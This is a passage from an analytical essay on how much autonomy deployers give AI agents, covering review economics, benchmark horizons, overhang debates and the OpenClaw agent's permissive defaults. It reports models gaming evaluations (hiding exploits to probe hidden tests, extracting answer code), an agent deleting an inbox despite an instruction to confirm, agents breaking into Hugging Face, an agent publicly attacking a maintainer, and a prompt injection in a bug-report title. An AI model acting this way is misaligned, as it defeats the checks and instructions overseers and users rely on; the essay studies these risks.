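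Newer models have longer time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% success rate, and success falls with task length as steeply as in the curve above, these models would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 74 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

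METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, the length of tasks that agents can complete with 99% reliability would grow from 4 minutes to 16 hours in a little over two years. Deployers who need that reliability would have a long wait, but one too short to treat today's limits as permanent.

A success rate at a given task length is also an average, and the rates for individual tasks can be far from it. METR examined how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose agent does one recurring job may therefore find that p is close to one or zero, and it would learn more from running that job fifty times than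 from any published horizon.

### Why benchmark success may not carry over

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, which affects the kind of work they contain. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require the agent to be sparing with a limited resource, and very few are punishing. This last difference matters a lot for the break-even rule, because an agent that fails at first and tries again can still earn a success on the benchmark, but if the first attempt sent a payment, the deployer has already lost L.

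Office work also has less clear goals. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR found that agents' success falls substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also closer to a new hire's times than to those of someone who knows the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

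Cheating causes a different problem. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon then depends on how METR counts those attempts:

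| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A deployer who wants working code would presumably count a cheat as a failure, but only if somebody notices it. An exploit that gets incorrect work past the tests lowers c as well as p, and under the break-even rule a lower c makes dropping the review easier to justify. The sensible course is to fix the check before loosening any permissions.

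GPT-5.6 Sol isn't an isolated case. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but tends to pursue what an AI grader would reward instead of what the user meant. That is one reviewer's impression, but an automatic score would miss this kind of failure.

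Data from real work suggests that these factors make a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon and the steepness used above would succeed on about 83% of six-hour tasks.

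Some of that difference comes from the measurements. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, its researchers may have been using several models, and an agent might have succeeded even when a researcher stepped in early. Naam tries to correct for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. After this adjustment, he puts the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, and he estimates about nine minutes from Google's data. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

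Naam's correction makes sense for judging a model's ability, but it is less useful to a deployer. If users send ambiguous requests and the agent guesses wrong, those errors cost money, so p should account for them.

The overall rate averages jobs with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If a review costs $20 and catches every error, the rule justifies dropping it for monitoring when an average error costs less than about $95, and for the serving code when an average error costs less than about $27. An unnoticed fault in a large training run could easily waste far more than $95, so even a 79% success rate probably doesn't justify leaving the agent alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour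 research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, so reviewing may also cost more than it appears to.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The test covers one small employer with demanding research work, but it is direct evidence that the most capable models can still fall short of what a deployer needs.

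### Simulated traps and real defects

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, makes the same distinction between capability and readiness, and reports a defect rate of 41.79% over 10,000 turns of simulated conversation with healthcare and finance agents. The simulations were full of adversarial traps designed to make an agent invent facts, misuse a tool or do something unsafe. Bousetouane warns that the figure isn't an expected failure rate in production, so it would be a mistake to use it as 1 − p.

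Each model in the simulation ran once with weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and once with a much fuller setup. With the fuller setup, the strongest model's defect rate fell from 48.98% to 0.84%, and a mid-sized model's fell from 49.79% to 0.54%. The smallest model also improved, but still failed 52.13% of the time. If similar results hold outside the simulation, p depends heavily on the deployer's setup, and a team could justify more autonomy without changing models.

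These numbers warrant caution because the models are older open ones from Meta's Llama family, and a small model running locally did most of the scoring. Healthcare and finance also had almost identical defect rates, 41.94% and 41.64%, which suggests the design of the traps mattered more than the field. Bousetouane works for the company whose testing tool supplied the traps.

He also proposes a readiness score that combines test behaviour, the quality of the agent's setup, compliance and governance. Lower scores predicted failure on separate traps almost perfectly, but there were only twelve configurations, and all six with the weak setup failed. Even with such limited evidence, it seems right that a critical safety failure caps the score below the level needed for release, however good the other results are. The break-even rule needs the same kind of exception.

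### Why software is easier to check

Software has an advantage in training because developers can reward a model automatically when its code passes tests. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found the most striking gains where answers are easy to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers METR's November evaluations, which moved away from such work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

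The same tests then help at deployment, because they catch errors without a human. Let a be the share of errors that automated tests catch before anyone looks at the work. The threshold for dropping human review becomes

p > 1 − s/((1 − a)cL)

Suppose a human review costs $20 and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs $20,000. Adding tests that catch 90% of errors lowers the reliability an agent needs to work without review from 99.9% to 99%. If an uncaught error costs only $200, the threshold with tests falls to zero, so the review is never worth its cost. This calculation slightly favors the tests, since the errors they miss are often ones a human would miss too.

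In medicine, a is often close to zero because a hospital can't test a treatment plan within a minute, the way a programmer can test a program by running it. A doctor who checks the plan has to go back to the patient's record, which makes s high. If she relies on the agent's summary instead, she may not notice what it left out, which makes c low. The loss may be permanent, and because it may take months to appear, the hospital learns about p slowly.

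Some parts of legal work are easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can check that a cited case exists, and a program can do much of that checking. But a lawyer has to repeat much of the research to find out whether the agent overlooked a better precedent, so that review takes nearly as much work as doing the job.

In finance, some of an agent's work is easier to check than the rest. When an agent reconciles two sets of accounts, a second program can check the totals for discrepancies. But it may take years to learn whether a lending decision was good. If the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the bank never finds out that the loan would have been repaid, so the bank's records will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

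## Is unused autonomy a danger in itself?

A deployer loses some time and money when an agent is reliable enough for a job but still has to stop and ask permission. Some people who study AI risk believe this also causes harm later, mostly to others.

One argument is roughly that unused autonomy is dangerous because it can build up and then suddenly be put to use. If models improve while permissions stay the same, the amount that agents could do but don't keeps growing. Then an obstacle could disappear, perhaps because a better tool arrives or a competitor gives its agents more autonomy first. Many deployers would loosen their settings at about the same time, and within weeks agents would take over work that would otherwise have passed to them over years. Because agents had done so little unsupervised before, deployers, insurers, regulators and security teams would face large failures without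 having practised on small ones.

One programmer who tires of nine approvals and switches to auto-approve puts hardly anyone at risk. If half a million programmers did so in the same month with the same model, they would all run into its faults at the same time. Individual deployers have little reason to worry about this combined risk, and the break-even rule for dropping a review doesn't include it.

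### Christiano's dry tinder

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a careful version of the argument in 2023, while defending the publication of research on what language-model agents could and couldn't do. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in the software that turns a model into an agent, and that software mattered a lot, then a small extra investment could make AI much more capable. Christiano called this "dry tinder". He argued that as commercial incentives grew, companies would invest more and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of them earlier would speed up progress now but slow it later, because fewer would be left to make.

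He put rough numbers on the trade. Speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents costs a day of preparation now, but he guessed that it would give back about half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study failures in systems close to the ones they fear, and governments pay more attention. If r is the part of a day that comes back and v is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net value is

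rv − 1

The trade breaks even when r = 0.5 and v = 2. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9. At v = 2, that range gives a net value between −1 and +0.8 days. The table adds two other values of v.

| Part of a day returned later (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
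| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If later days are worth no more than present ones, speeding up is never worthwhile anywhere in his range. At v = 4, it is worthwhile whenever more than a quarter of a day is regained later for each day lost now. Christiano thought v could be well above 2, particularly for policy. He considered a day of policy work in 2023 far better than two days a few years earlier, and expected several more doublings. The calculation can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on v and the fraction of a day regained, and nobody has measured either.

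The value of r also changes over time. Christiano pointed out that it must average zero over all forms of AI progress, because speeding up everything by one day makes everything arrive a day sooner. He expected r to be positive where investment was low and could still grow, and negative where investment was already high. In 2023, investment in agents was plausibly low. Agents have since become major commercial products at OpenAI and Anthropic, so their r has probably fallen. If it is now 0.2 and v is still 2, speeding up agents by a day has a net value of −0.6 days.

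The overhang argument alone left Christiano ambivalent, and he said he would hesitate to accelerate agents deliberately for the sake of safety. He still leaned in favour of agents because one working in steps people can read seemed safer than a system optimised from end to end. He also thought such agents might become as useful as humans before there was any serious reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the scorer wanted. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against that hope.

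### From missing investment to withheld permission

Christiano was writing about agent designs that nobody had paid to develop. It isn't obvious that his argument also applies to permissions that deployers withhold.

When a developer finds a better way to give an agent memory, others can copy it, so early investment leaves fewer such discoveries to make later. But each deployer sets its own permissions. One company can loosen its settings without changing anyone else's, and the gap between the autonomy it allows and the autonomy that is warranted may soon reopen. Suppose it lets an agent work alone on one-hour jobs when two-hour jobs would be warranted, and then raises the limit to two hours. If the warranted length doubles every four months, the new limit will be half the warranted length four months later.

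Christiano's arithmetic also doesn't fully apply to permissions, because it counts days of AI progress. Letting an agent send invoices without approval doesn't make more powerful models arrive sooner, except perhaps through the revenue it earns for the developer. The immediate harm comes from the agent's mistakes. The possible benefit is that the deployer, and anyone who hears about those mistakes, will be better prepared when agents do more. To defend the argument as applied to permissions, someone would have to show that this benefit outweighs the harm.

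However, a change in permissions can put unused autonomy to use faster than a change in agent design. A new harness may take months to build, but a programmer can switch on auto-approve in a second. She can also reverse that decision, unlike developers who have published a design.

### How much ability is still hidden?

The argument also assumes that models can do much more than their users have discovered, and people disagree about how much more. In the month GPT-4 was released, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it had a "capability overhang", since neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do or of how people might misuse it (quoted in Willison, 2023).

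Gabriel Alfour generalized this in a 2025 LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. He observed that when GPT-3 came out, most of the abilities people now associate with it were unknown. Companies could study their existing models thoroughly before training new ones, but they mostly move on because they are racing. Each generation of models therefore has abilities that nobody has found, and Alfour believes people consistently underestimate them because they tend to treat unknowns as if they didn't exist.

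Alfour's main concern is safety policy. Many proposals set a red line, a level of capability at which a developer must stop or add safeguards, and rely on tests to show when a model reaches it. If testers draw out only part of what a model can do, it may be well past the line when the tests first detect a problem. He thinks relying on such tests assumes the testers are better at drawing out a model's abilities than researchers will be in two, five or ten years.

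One commenter's best guess was that the elicitation gap had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so draws out much of the ability that is easy to reach. The commenter thought that spending far more computation on each answer might match six to twelve months of progress, but was expensive enough to be rather impractical. They still thought that models might be under-elicited on messy tasks whose goals are hard to check, and that a decent amount of effort could make them considerably more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon.

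Alfour argued that harnesses such as Cursor and Claude Code make models much better at programming, and cited the existence of these products as evidence. Another commenter doubted that the effect was large. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, Claude Opus 4 reportedly solved 67% with little more than a command line, against 74% in the comparison result. The commenter added that METR had worked hard on its own agents and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train better models.

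A later test supports the doubters. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial harnesses with METR's standard ones, using bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) to check how stable the differences were. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

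The comparison covered two models and the kind of task METR uses, so a specialised harness could still make a big difference in other fields, such as accounting. The researcher also noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often finished by writing a report to a user who obviously wasn't there and offering to do more, so a harness designed for supervised work may not be the best one for testing how well an agent works alone.

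A very poor harness can hide a model's ability. When METR (2024) adapted a standard agent for an earlier study of improvements made after training, the agent performed very badly until the researchers added ways to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. These are routine features, and once a harness has them, improving it further may not help much.

It is less clear whether agents fail at messier work because they lack the ability or because no one has elicited it. One participant in the thread blamed a lack of elicitation for many of the mistakes agents make in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and in AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals on computers. Another replied that models may be worse at operating a computer than at writing code. In Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop rather badly, and Anthropic attributed many of its mistakes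 to inadequate prompts and business tools.

The commenter who thought the gap had shrunk also suggested estimating a rough limit on it by looking at how well a model does on the kinds of task its developer trained it for, and assuming that it could do as well on messy tasks with more work. Another participant objected that this can't rule out surprises, especially if elicitation methods gradually stop working on more advanced models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that training a model on human demonstrations may not reveal its full ability if it would do better with a strategy no human would use, or if it needs more examples than the tester has. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

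Someone in the thread proposed testing the dispute by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people elicited their abilities as well as possible. If they could, Alfour would be right that models have a large reserve of unused ability. The harness results suggest that better harnesses alone wouldn't be enough for the older models to match today's at coding. But the commenter who doubted the value of harnesses conceded that reasoning models, which developers produce by further training, had revealed hidden potential in earlier models. Alfour's point about safety tests holds either way, because failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

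All of this concerns capability, not permission. If elicitation suddenly improved, agents on auto-approve could use the new ability at once, but others would still have to ask for permission, which would slow the jump in autonomy.

### Altman's case for moving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used an overhang argument in 2023 to justify developing AI quickly, according to his critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They describe it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that if developers build each new system as soon as they can, the smartest AIs will need a large share of the world's computing hardware to run, so no breakthrough could release thousands of fast, powerful copies at once. Change would come gradually, and people would have time to adapt.

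Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady progress can still suddenly change what a system can do. An AI that needs much of the world's computing power might design better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand faster successors. If training a model takes more hardware than running it, that hardware is freed up when training ends, and the overhang appears anyway. Their deeper objection is that building smarter AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make an AI care about what its designers want.

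They also call Altman's argument an excuse, noting that he later pursued a dramatic expansion of computing hardware. An insincere argument can still be correct, but his conduct illustrates a practical difficulty, which is that using up an overhang can also create demand for more hardware. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter noted that AI's success had sped up chip production and led companies to build or restart nuclear power plants for data centres. Something similar could happen with autonomy if customers who let agents do more also pay for the development of better ones, widening the gap that the extra permission was supposed to close.

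Participants in that discussion also complained about how people use overhang arguments. They reasoned that slowing AI development directly allows more time, so anyone who claims that an overhang would outweigh this has to show it for a specific proposal. The same burden applies to permissions. Giving agents more autonomy directly leads them to make more of their mistakes without a human watching, so anyone who thinks more autonomy will reduce risk overall needs to explain by how much.

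People who think unused autonomy is dangerous can still oppose building agents quickly. In *The Agency Overhang*, Ladish repeatedly denied that his argument was a reason to hurry. He recommended pausing the training of more powerful models, then experimenting slowly with agents, starting with systems as weak as GPT-3. More autonomy would shrink the gap between capability and autonomy, but pausing capability growth can also keep that gap from widening.

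### Unused autonomy as a safety margin

People who prefer tight permissions can regard the gap as protection. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than its posted limit, and nobody considers the spare strength dangerous. Similarly, a deployer that lets an agent do a little less than the tests justify has some protection if the tests are wrong.

But uncertainty alone doesn't justify such a margin, at least when a company can absorb its losses. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs $400, so the break-even success rate is 95%. The company doesn't know whether its agent succeeds 99% or 91% of the time and considers both equally likely. Without review, errors would cost $4 per job in the first case and $36 in the second. The average is $20, the same as the price of the review, just as it would be if the company knew the rate was 95%.

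A margin is worth having when mistakes are likely to be in one direction. For example, tests are often easier than real work, and a deployer's estimate of its losses may leave out ruin or harm to other people. These are strong reasons for caution, but they also suggest that the agent warrants less autonomy than its test results indicate. When a deployer withholds permission for these reasons, little or none of the withheld autonomy is really unused.

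This removes some of the disagreement. A defender of safety margins may be thinking of a bank that makes an agent wait before transferring money, while someone worried about overhangs may be thinking of a programmer who approves harmless test runs. Both can be right, but they still disagree about restrictions that are stricter than any known risk justifies. These restrictions can help against a risk nobody has measured, such as a new way for an attacker to manipulate the agent, because they limit the damage whatever the cause.

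The comparison with a bridge fails in two respects. AI agents can become more capable every few months while their permissions stay the same, but a bridge doesn't keep getting stronger after its weight limit is posted. A driver also gains little by ignoring the limit, while a company may gain a great deal by removing an approval its competitors still require. As the overhang argument holds, a margin that disappears under the first serious pressure offers less protection than it seems to.

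Whether the gap is more like tinder or more like a margin depends on four conditions.

### The potential has to be real

An ability counts as unused autonomy only if it is reliable enough for the job, as is often the case in software. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reported that AIs could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to verify, and that this had shortened his timelines for AI progress. Outside easily verified software work, there may be much less unused autonomy than headline results suggest, because a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people many hours may reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take them minutes.

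The danger comes from giving agents more autonomy than they warrant, so it is also somewhat odd to treat unused autonomy as the dangerous part. Most deployers would be better off if they released exactly the autonomy their agents warrant. But a company that keeps every approval requirement for two years and then drops them all in a week won't have separated the tasks its agent can handle alone, such as repairing tests, from those that still need approval, such as live deployments. It will fix the unused autonomy in test repairs but create excess autonomy in deployments.

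The gap therefore isn't harmful in itself, but a large one can make overshooting more likely. Managers who learn that their agents have been waiting needlessly for approval may lose faith in all the approvals, including the useful ones. But a company with a large gap can also loosen its settings further before it overshoots. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company loosens them task by task or all at once.

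### Release has to outrun the response

How fast agents' unsupervised work grows matters only relative to how quickly people can react. If the amount doubles every month and a regulator needs six months to respond to a new kind of failure, it will be 64 times as large by the time the regulator responds. If it doubles every six months, it will be only twice as large. A company that can revoke an agent's credentials within a day has little reason to worry about either rate.

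Ladish thought that a transition taking weeks or months would still be dangerously fast, partly because people would underestimate how soon it could happen. But he was describing models that gain the ability to plan, and there are further obstacles to a change in permissions. The agent needs access to files and accounts, someone has to give it larger jobs, and the company has to arrange for people to check its output. Christiano expected the unglamorous work of fitting products to particular fields to matter more than most general innovations in agent design. In OpenAI's data on Codex, workplaces with the same models used them very differently, which suggests that these obstacles take time to overcome.

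These obstacles matter less for a deployer that has already cleared them. At a software company whose agents have full access to its code, plenty of work and automated tests, an approval prompt may be the only remaining limit on the agents' autonomy. If many companies reach that position before they change the approval setting, their agents could start using the extra autonomy quickly. A vendor update could even change the setting for all of them on the same day.

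### Earlier exposure has to teach something

If letting agents do more now brings no benefit, it only makes the mistakes start sooner. A commenter in another forum discussion was more optimistic, arguing that AI systems with harmful tendencies would do many bad things before they could take over the world. Even if developers missed the problem in the laboratory, they would see it in real use while the damage was still limited. Deploying systems gradually as they improve would then warn developers of the problem.

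Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that this kind of experience will solve the problem they care about most. A company can learn from an agent's mistakes that it needs better backups without learning what the model would do if it were much more capable. They add that solving alignment takes research that people have to do in sequence, so more incidents in the same year wouldn't necessarily speed it up. This objection seems strong when the danger is a superhuman AI, but it is much weaker for an agent that deletes the wrong database, because an engineer can install a remedy within days.

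A deployer also has to be able to learn from loosening a limit. Teams without a benchmark, like most of those that Pan and colleagues interviewed, might never find out how the error rate changed. A company can also learn some things without real exposure, by letting its agent work unsupervised on copies of old jobs and comparing the results with what its employees did.

Waiting can be useful for the same reason. One participant in the hardware discussion said an overhang would defeat a pause in AI development only if, among other things, the pause lasted long enough for computing power to accumulate but not long enough for safety researchers to make meaningful progress. Similarly, a year of restricting an agent's permissions is wasted if nobody studies the agent in that time. If a company uses the year to collect error rates, it will have more unused autonomy at the end, but it will also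 know which parts it can safely release.

Christiano's broader case for publishing capability research supports this. He thought a much better and wider understanding of what language models can do could reduce risk by tens of per cent, partly because developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions. Testing agents and publishing the results would provide some of that understanding without requiring deployers to change any permissions.

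### Permission has to limit what agents do

Removing an approval requirement leads to a lot more activity only if the requirement was preventing it. Some requirements clearly do prevent it. An agent that can't reach the payments system until a manager grants access will make no payments before then, and may make thousands afterwards.

Much of the autonomy that permission prompts seem to hold back is already in use, though no one announced the change. Claude Code users accept nearly every prompt, often apparently without reading it, so switching to auto-approve would allow little that they don't already allow.

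An agent may also get around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. When this happens, the deployer's settings show what the deployer intended to permit but are a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The view that unused autonomy is a safety margin depends equally on this condition. A permission prompt that a tired programmer accepts without reading leaves very little autonomy unused and provides very little protection. A deployer that wants a margin would do better to withhold the credential itself and record what evidence would persuade it to grant it.

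## What could make deployers extend autonomy suddenly?

Suppose 100 deployers use similar agents and rely on the same measurements of the agents' success rate. Each deployer will stop reviewing its agent's work once the measured rate passes a threshold it has chosen. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 90% to 100%, a rise in the measured rate from 98% to 99% leads ten deployers to stop reviewing. If 60 deployers instead share a threshold of 98.5%, the same rise leads at least 60 to stop at once.

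Deployers who set their own bars would probably choose different ones. Under the break-even rule, if a review costs $20 and catches every error, a company that loses about $1,330 per error would stop reviewing at 98.5% accuracy, and one that loses $200 would stop at 90%. Companies are more likely to share a bar when someone else sets it. For example, an insurer might cover unsupervised agents only above a certain score, or an industry standard might include one.

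A shared vendor can cause many deployers to extend autonomy at once, even when their bars differ. Suppose one vendor supplies 60 of the 100, with bars ranging evenly from 90% to 100%, and all 60 have kept manual approval because it was the default. When the agent reaches 99%, the vendor makes auto-approve the default. For 54 of these customers, the change extends autonomy that their bars already justified. The other six require more than 99%, so they now have excess autonomy unless they notice the change and reverse it.

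Shared defaults already affect security in this way. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It estimates that 6.8% of them are open to anyone without authentication. Most of the evidence consisted of three recurring lines of configuration, which current templates make the easiest choice. The census concludes that changing the templates would take the least effort of any way to reduce the risk, so a default can also tighten permissions in many places at once.

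### A new tool: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under another name. It quickly became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. By the end of the month, the project claimed 2 million visitors in one week and over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

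Users connect OpenClaw to an existing model, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini; it came with no new model of its own. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the security company Trend Micro, compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and rates the two about equal on most capabilities, including deciding how to pursue a goal. ChatGPT Agent was better with images and sound, while OpenClaw remembered more between sessions and could talk to other agents. Trend Micro was most worried about the difference in permissions. ChatGPT Agent asks before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers, but OpenClaw's users can let it do both without asking.

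OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without approval by default, according to *Exec approvals*, the project's guide to command permissions. The guide calls this "YOLO" mode, and users who want to approve commands have to tighten the settings. The documentation for version 2026.5.7 describes the same default. Another copy of the guide says this is "now" the default, so earlier versions may have required approval more often, and it isn't clear which setting most people had during the first rush.

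This default can also loosen permissions in another company's product. When OpenClaw runs Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, in YOLO mode, it bypasses that agent's permission checks from the start unless the user overrides this. A programmer who has kept manual approval in Claude Code could therefore lose it on work that goes through OpenClaw.

The number of people who adopted OpenClaw is uncertain. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* reports over 250,000 stars in less than four months, but people can star a project without installing it. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions of installations, while the developer's own announcement mentions only stars and visitors. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, cites figures from other sources of over 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April. It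 also cites about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. That would be nearly every running copy, so at least one of these figures is doubtful.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counts monthly changes to OpenClaw's core code, which rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. It also tracks ClawHub, a public registry of "skills", which are written instructions for using particular tools. The registry grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June, with the most new listings created in March. Half the listings had 515 downloads or fewer, so the registry's size is a poor measure of use. The counts suggest that activity rose very fast and then partly fell back, but they don't show how many people gave an agent more autonomy.

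Problems appeared within weeks. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was only text the model was supposed to follow. An approval rule enforced by the harness could have blocked the deletions until she answered.

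Krebs on Security also reports that security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. An outsider could use such a panel to read the owner's private messages, take the agent's credentials and impersonate the owner. In another case, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, a coding assistant. The instruction led to an infected update that installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. Some early OpenClaw installations therefore happened without anyone deciding to extend autonomy.

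A user's choice of settings could harm other people. Willison (2026) describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May, or nearly six a day. An advisory records a security problem that somebody found and disclosed, so the total also reflects how many people were looking for flaws.

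In March, about six weeks after OpenClaw took off, the Chinese government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install the agent on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Under separate guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database, users were to grant only minimum permissions and keep audit logs on. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developers who built on OpenClaw. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said that Chinese regulators usually respond extremely fast to new technology but that adoption was still outpacing them.

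OpenClaw is good evidence that a new harness with loose permissions can put existing models to work within weeks, but weaker evidence that anyone had been restricting those models needlessly. Given what happened to Yue's inbox, it seems sensible that ChatGPT Agent asks before it sends an email. OpenClaw probably released some unused autonomy, such as routine reminders and summaries, but the same broad permissions also released excess autonomy.

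OpenClaw's influence may also outlast the initial rush to adopt it. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and promised to support the project through a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Version 2.0, released at the end of August, made OpenClaw easier to install but still left its sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, off by default.

### Trust and new ways to approve

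In established products, people usually extend permission more gradually. Experienced Claude Code users choose full auto-approve about twice as often as newcomers, and users make that switch at different times. Trust that grows through experience therefore works much like the evenly spread bars and is unlikely to cause a jump by itself.

Approval settings can widen an agent's permissions without anyone deciding to widen them. OpenClaw can be set to keep a list of allowed commands and ask only about the rest. When the user chooses "always allow" for a command, it joins the list, which keeps growing unless the user prunes it. One entry may also allow much more than the user intended. For example, allowing the command that starts Python lets the agent run almost any Python program, unless the user also restricts what the command may run.

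Another OpenClaw option, when switched on, allows programs on linked machines if known skills refer to them, so installing a skill can widen permission too. Xiong and Zhang found that 85% of the skills they could read contained text matching at least one privileged capability, most often running shell commands or using the network. These matches don't show what a skill would do when run, because that also depends on the user's settings. 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little visible sign that other users had examined them.

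A new approval mode can extend much more autonomy at once. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how Claude Code users in 2026 can confine the agent to a sandbox. The user defines which files and network domains commands can access, and the operating system enforces those limits. Claude can then run most shell commands without asking for approval.

A sandbox increases the autonomy an agent warrants by limiting the loss from an error. Suppose it cuts that loss from $20,000 to $200, and a review costs $20 and catches every error. The success rate above which skipping the review saves money on average then falls from 99.9% to 90%. A company whose agent succeeds 95% of the time can now drop the review, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. If the user has set the sandbox's limits correctly and they hold, the sandbox extends autonomy suddenly without making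 it excessive.

Anthropic's auto mode instead keeps the approval step but has a classifier do it. Anthropic made this mode the default in August, which changed the starting permission for many people who had never considered changing it themselves. This resembles the vendor with 60 customers, except that an automated check replaced the human one.

When many users rely on one automated check, they share its mistakes. ClawHub displays results from three scanners that look for suspicious skills. Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing those results, then weighted the sample to represent a pool of 276. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The pool is too small and selective to describe the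 whole registry, but users who trusted a clean result would often have been wrong about the same skills.

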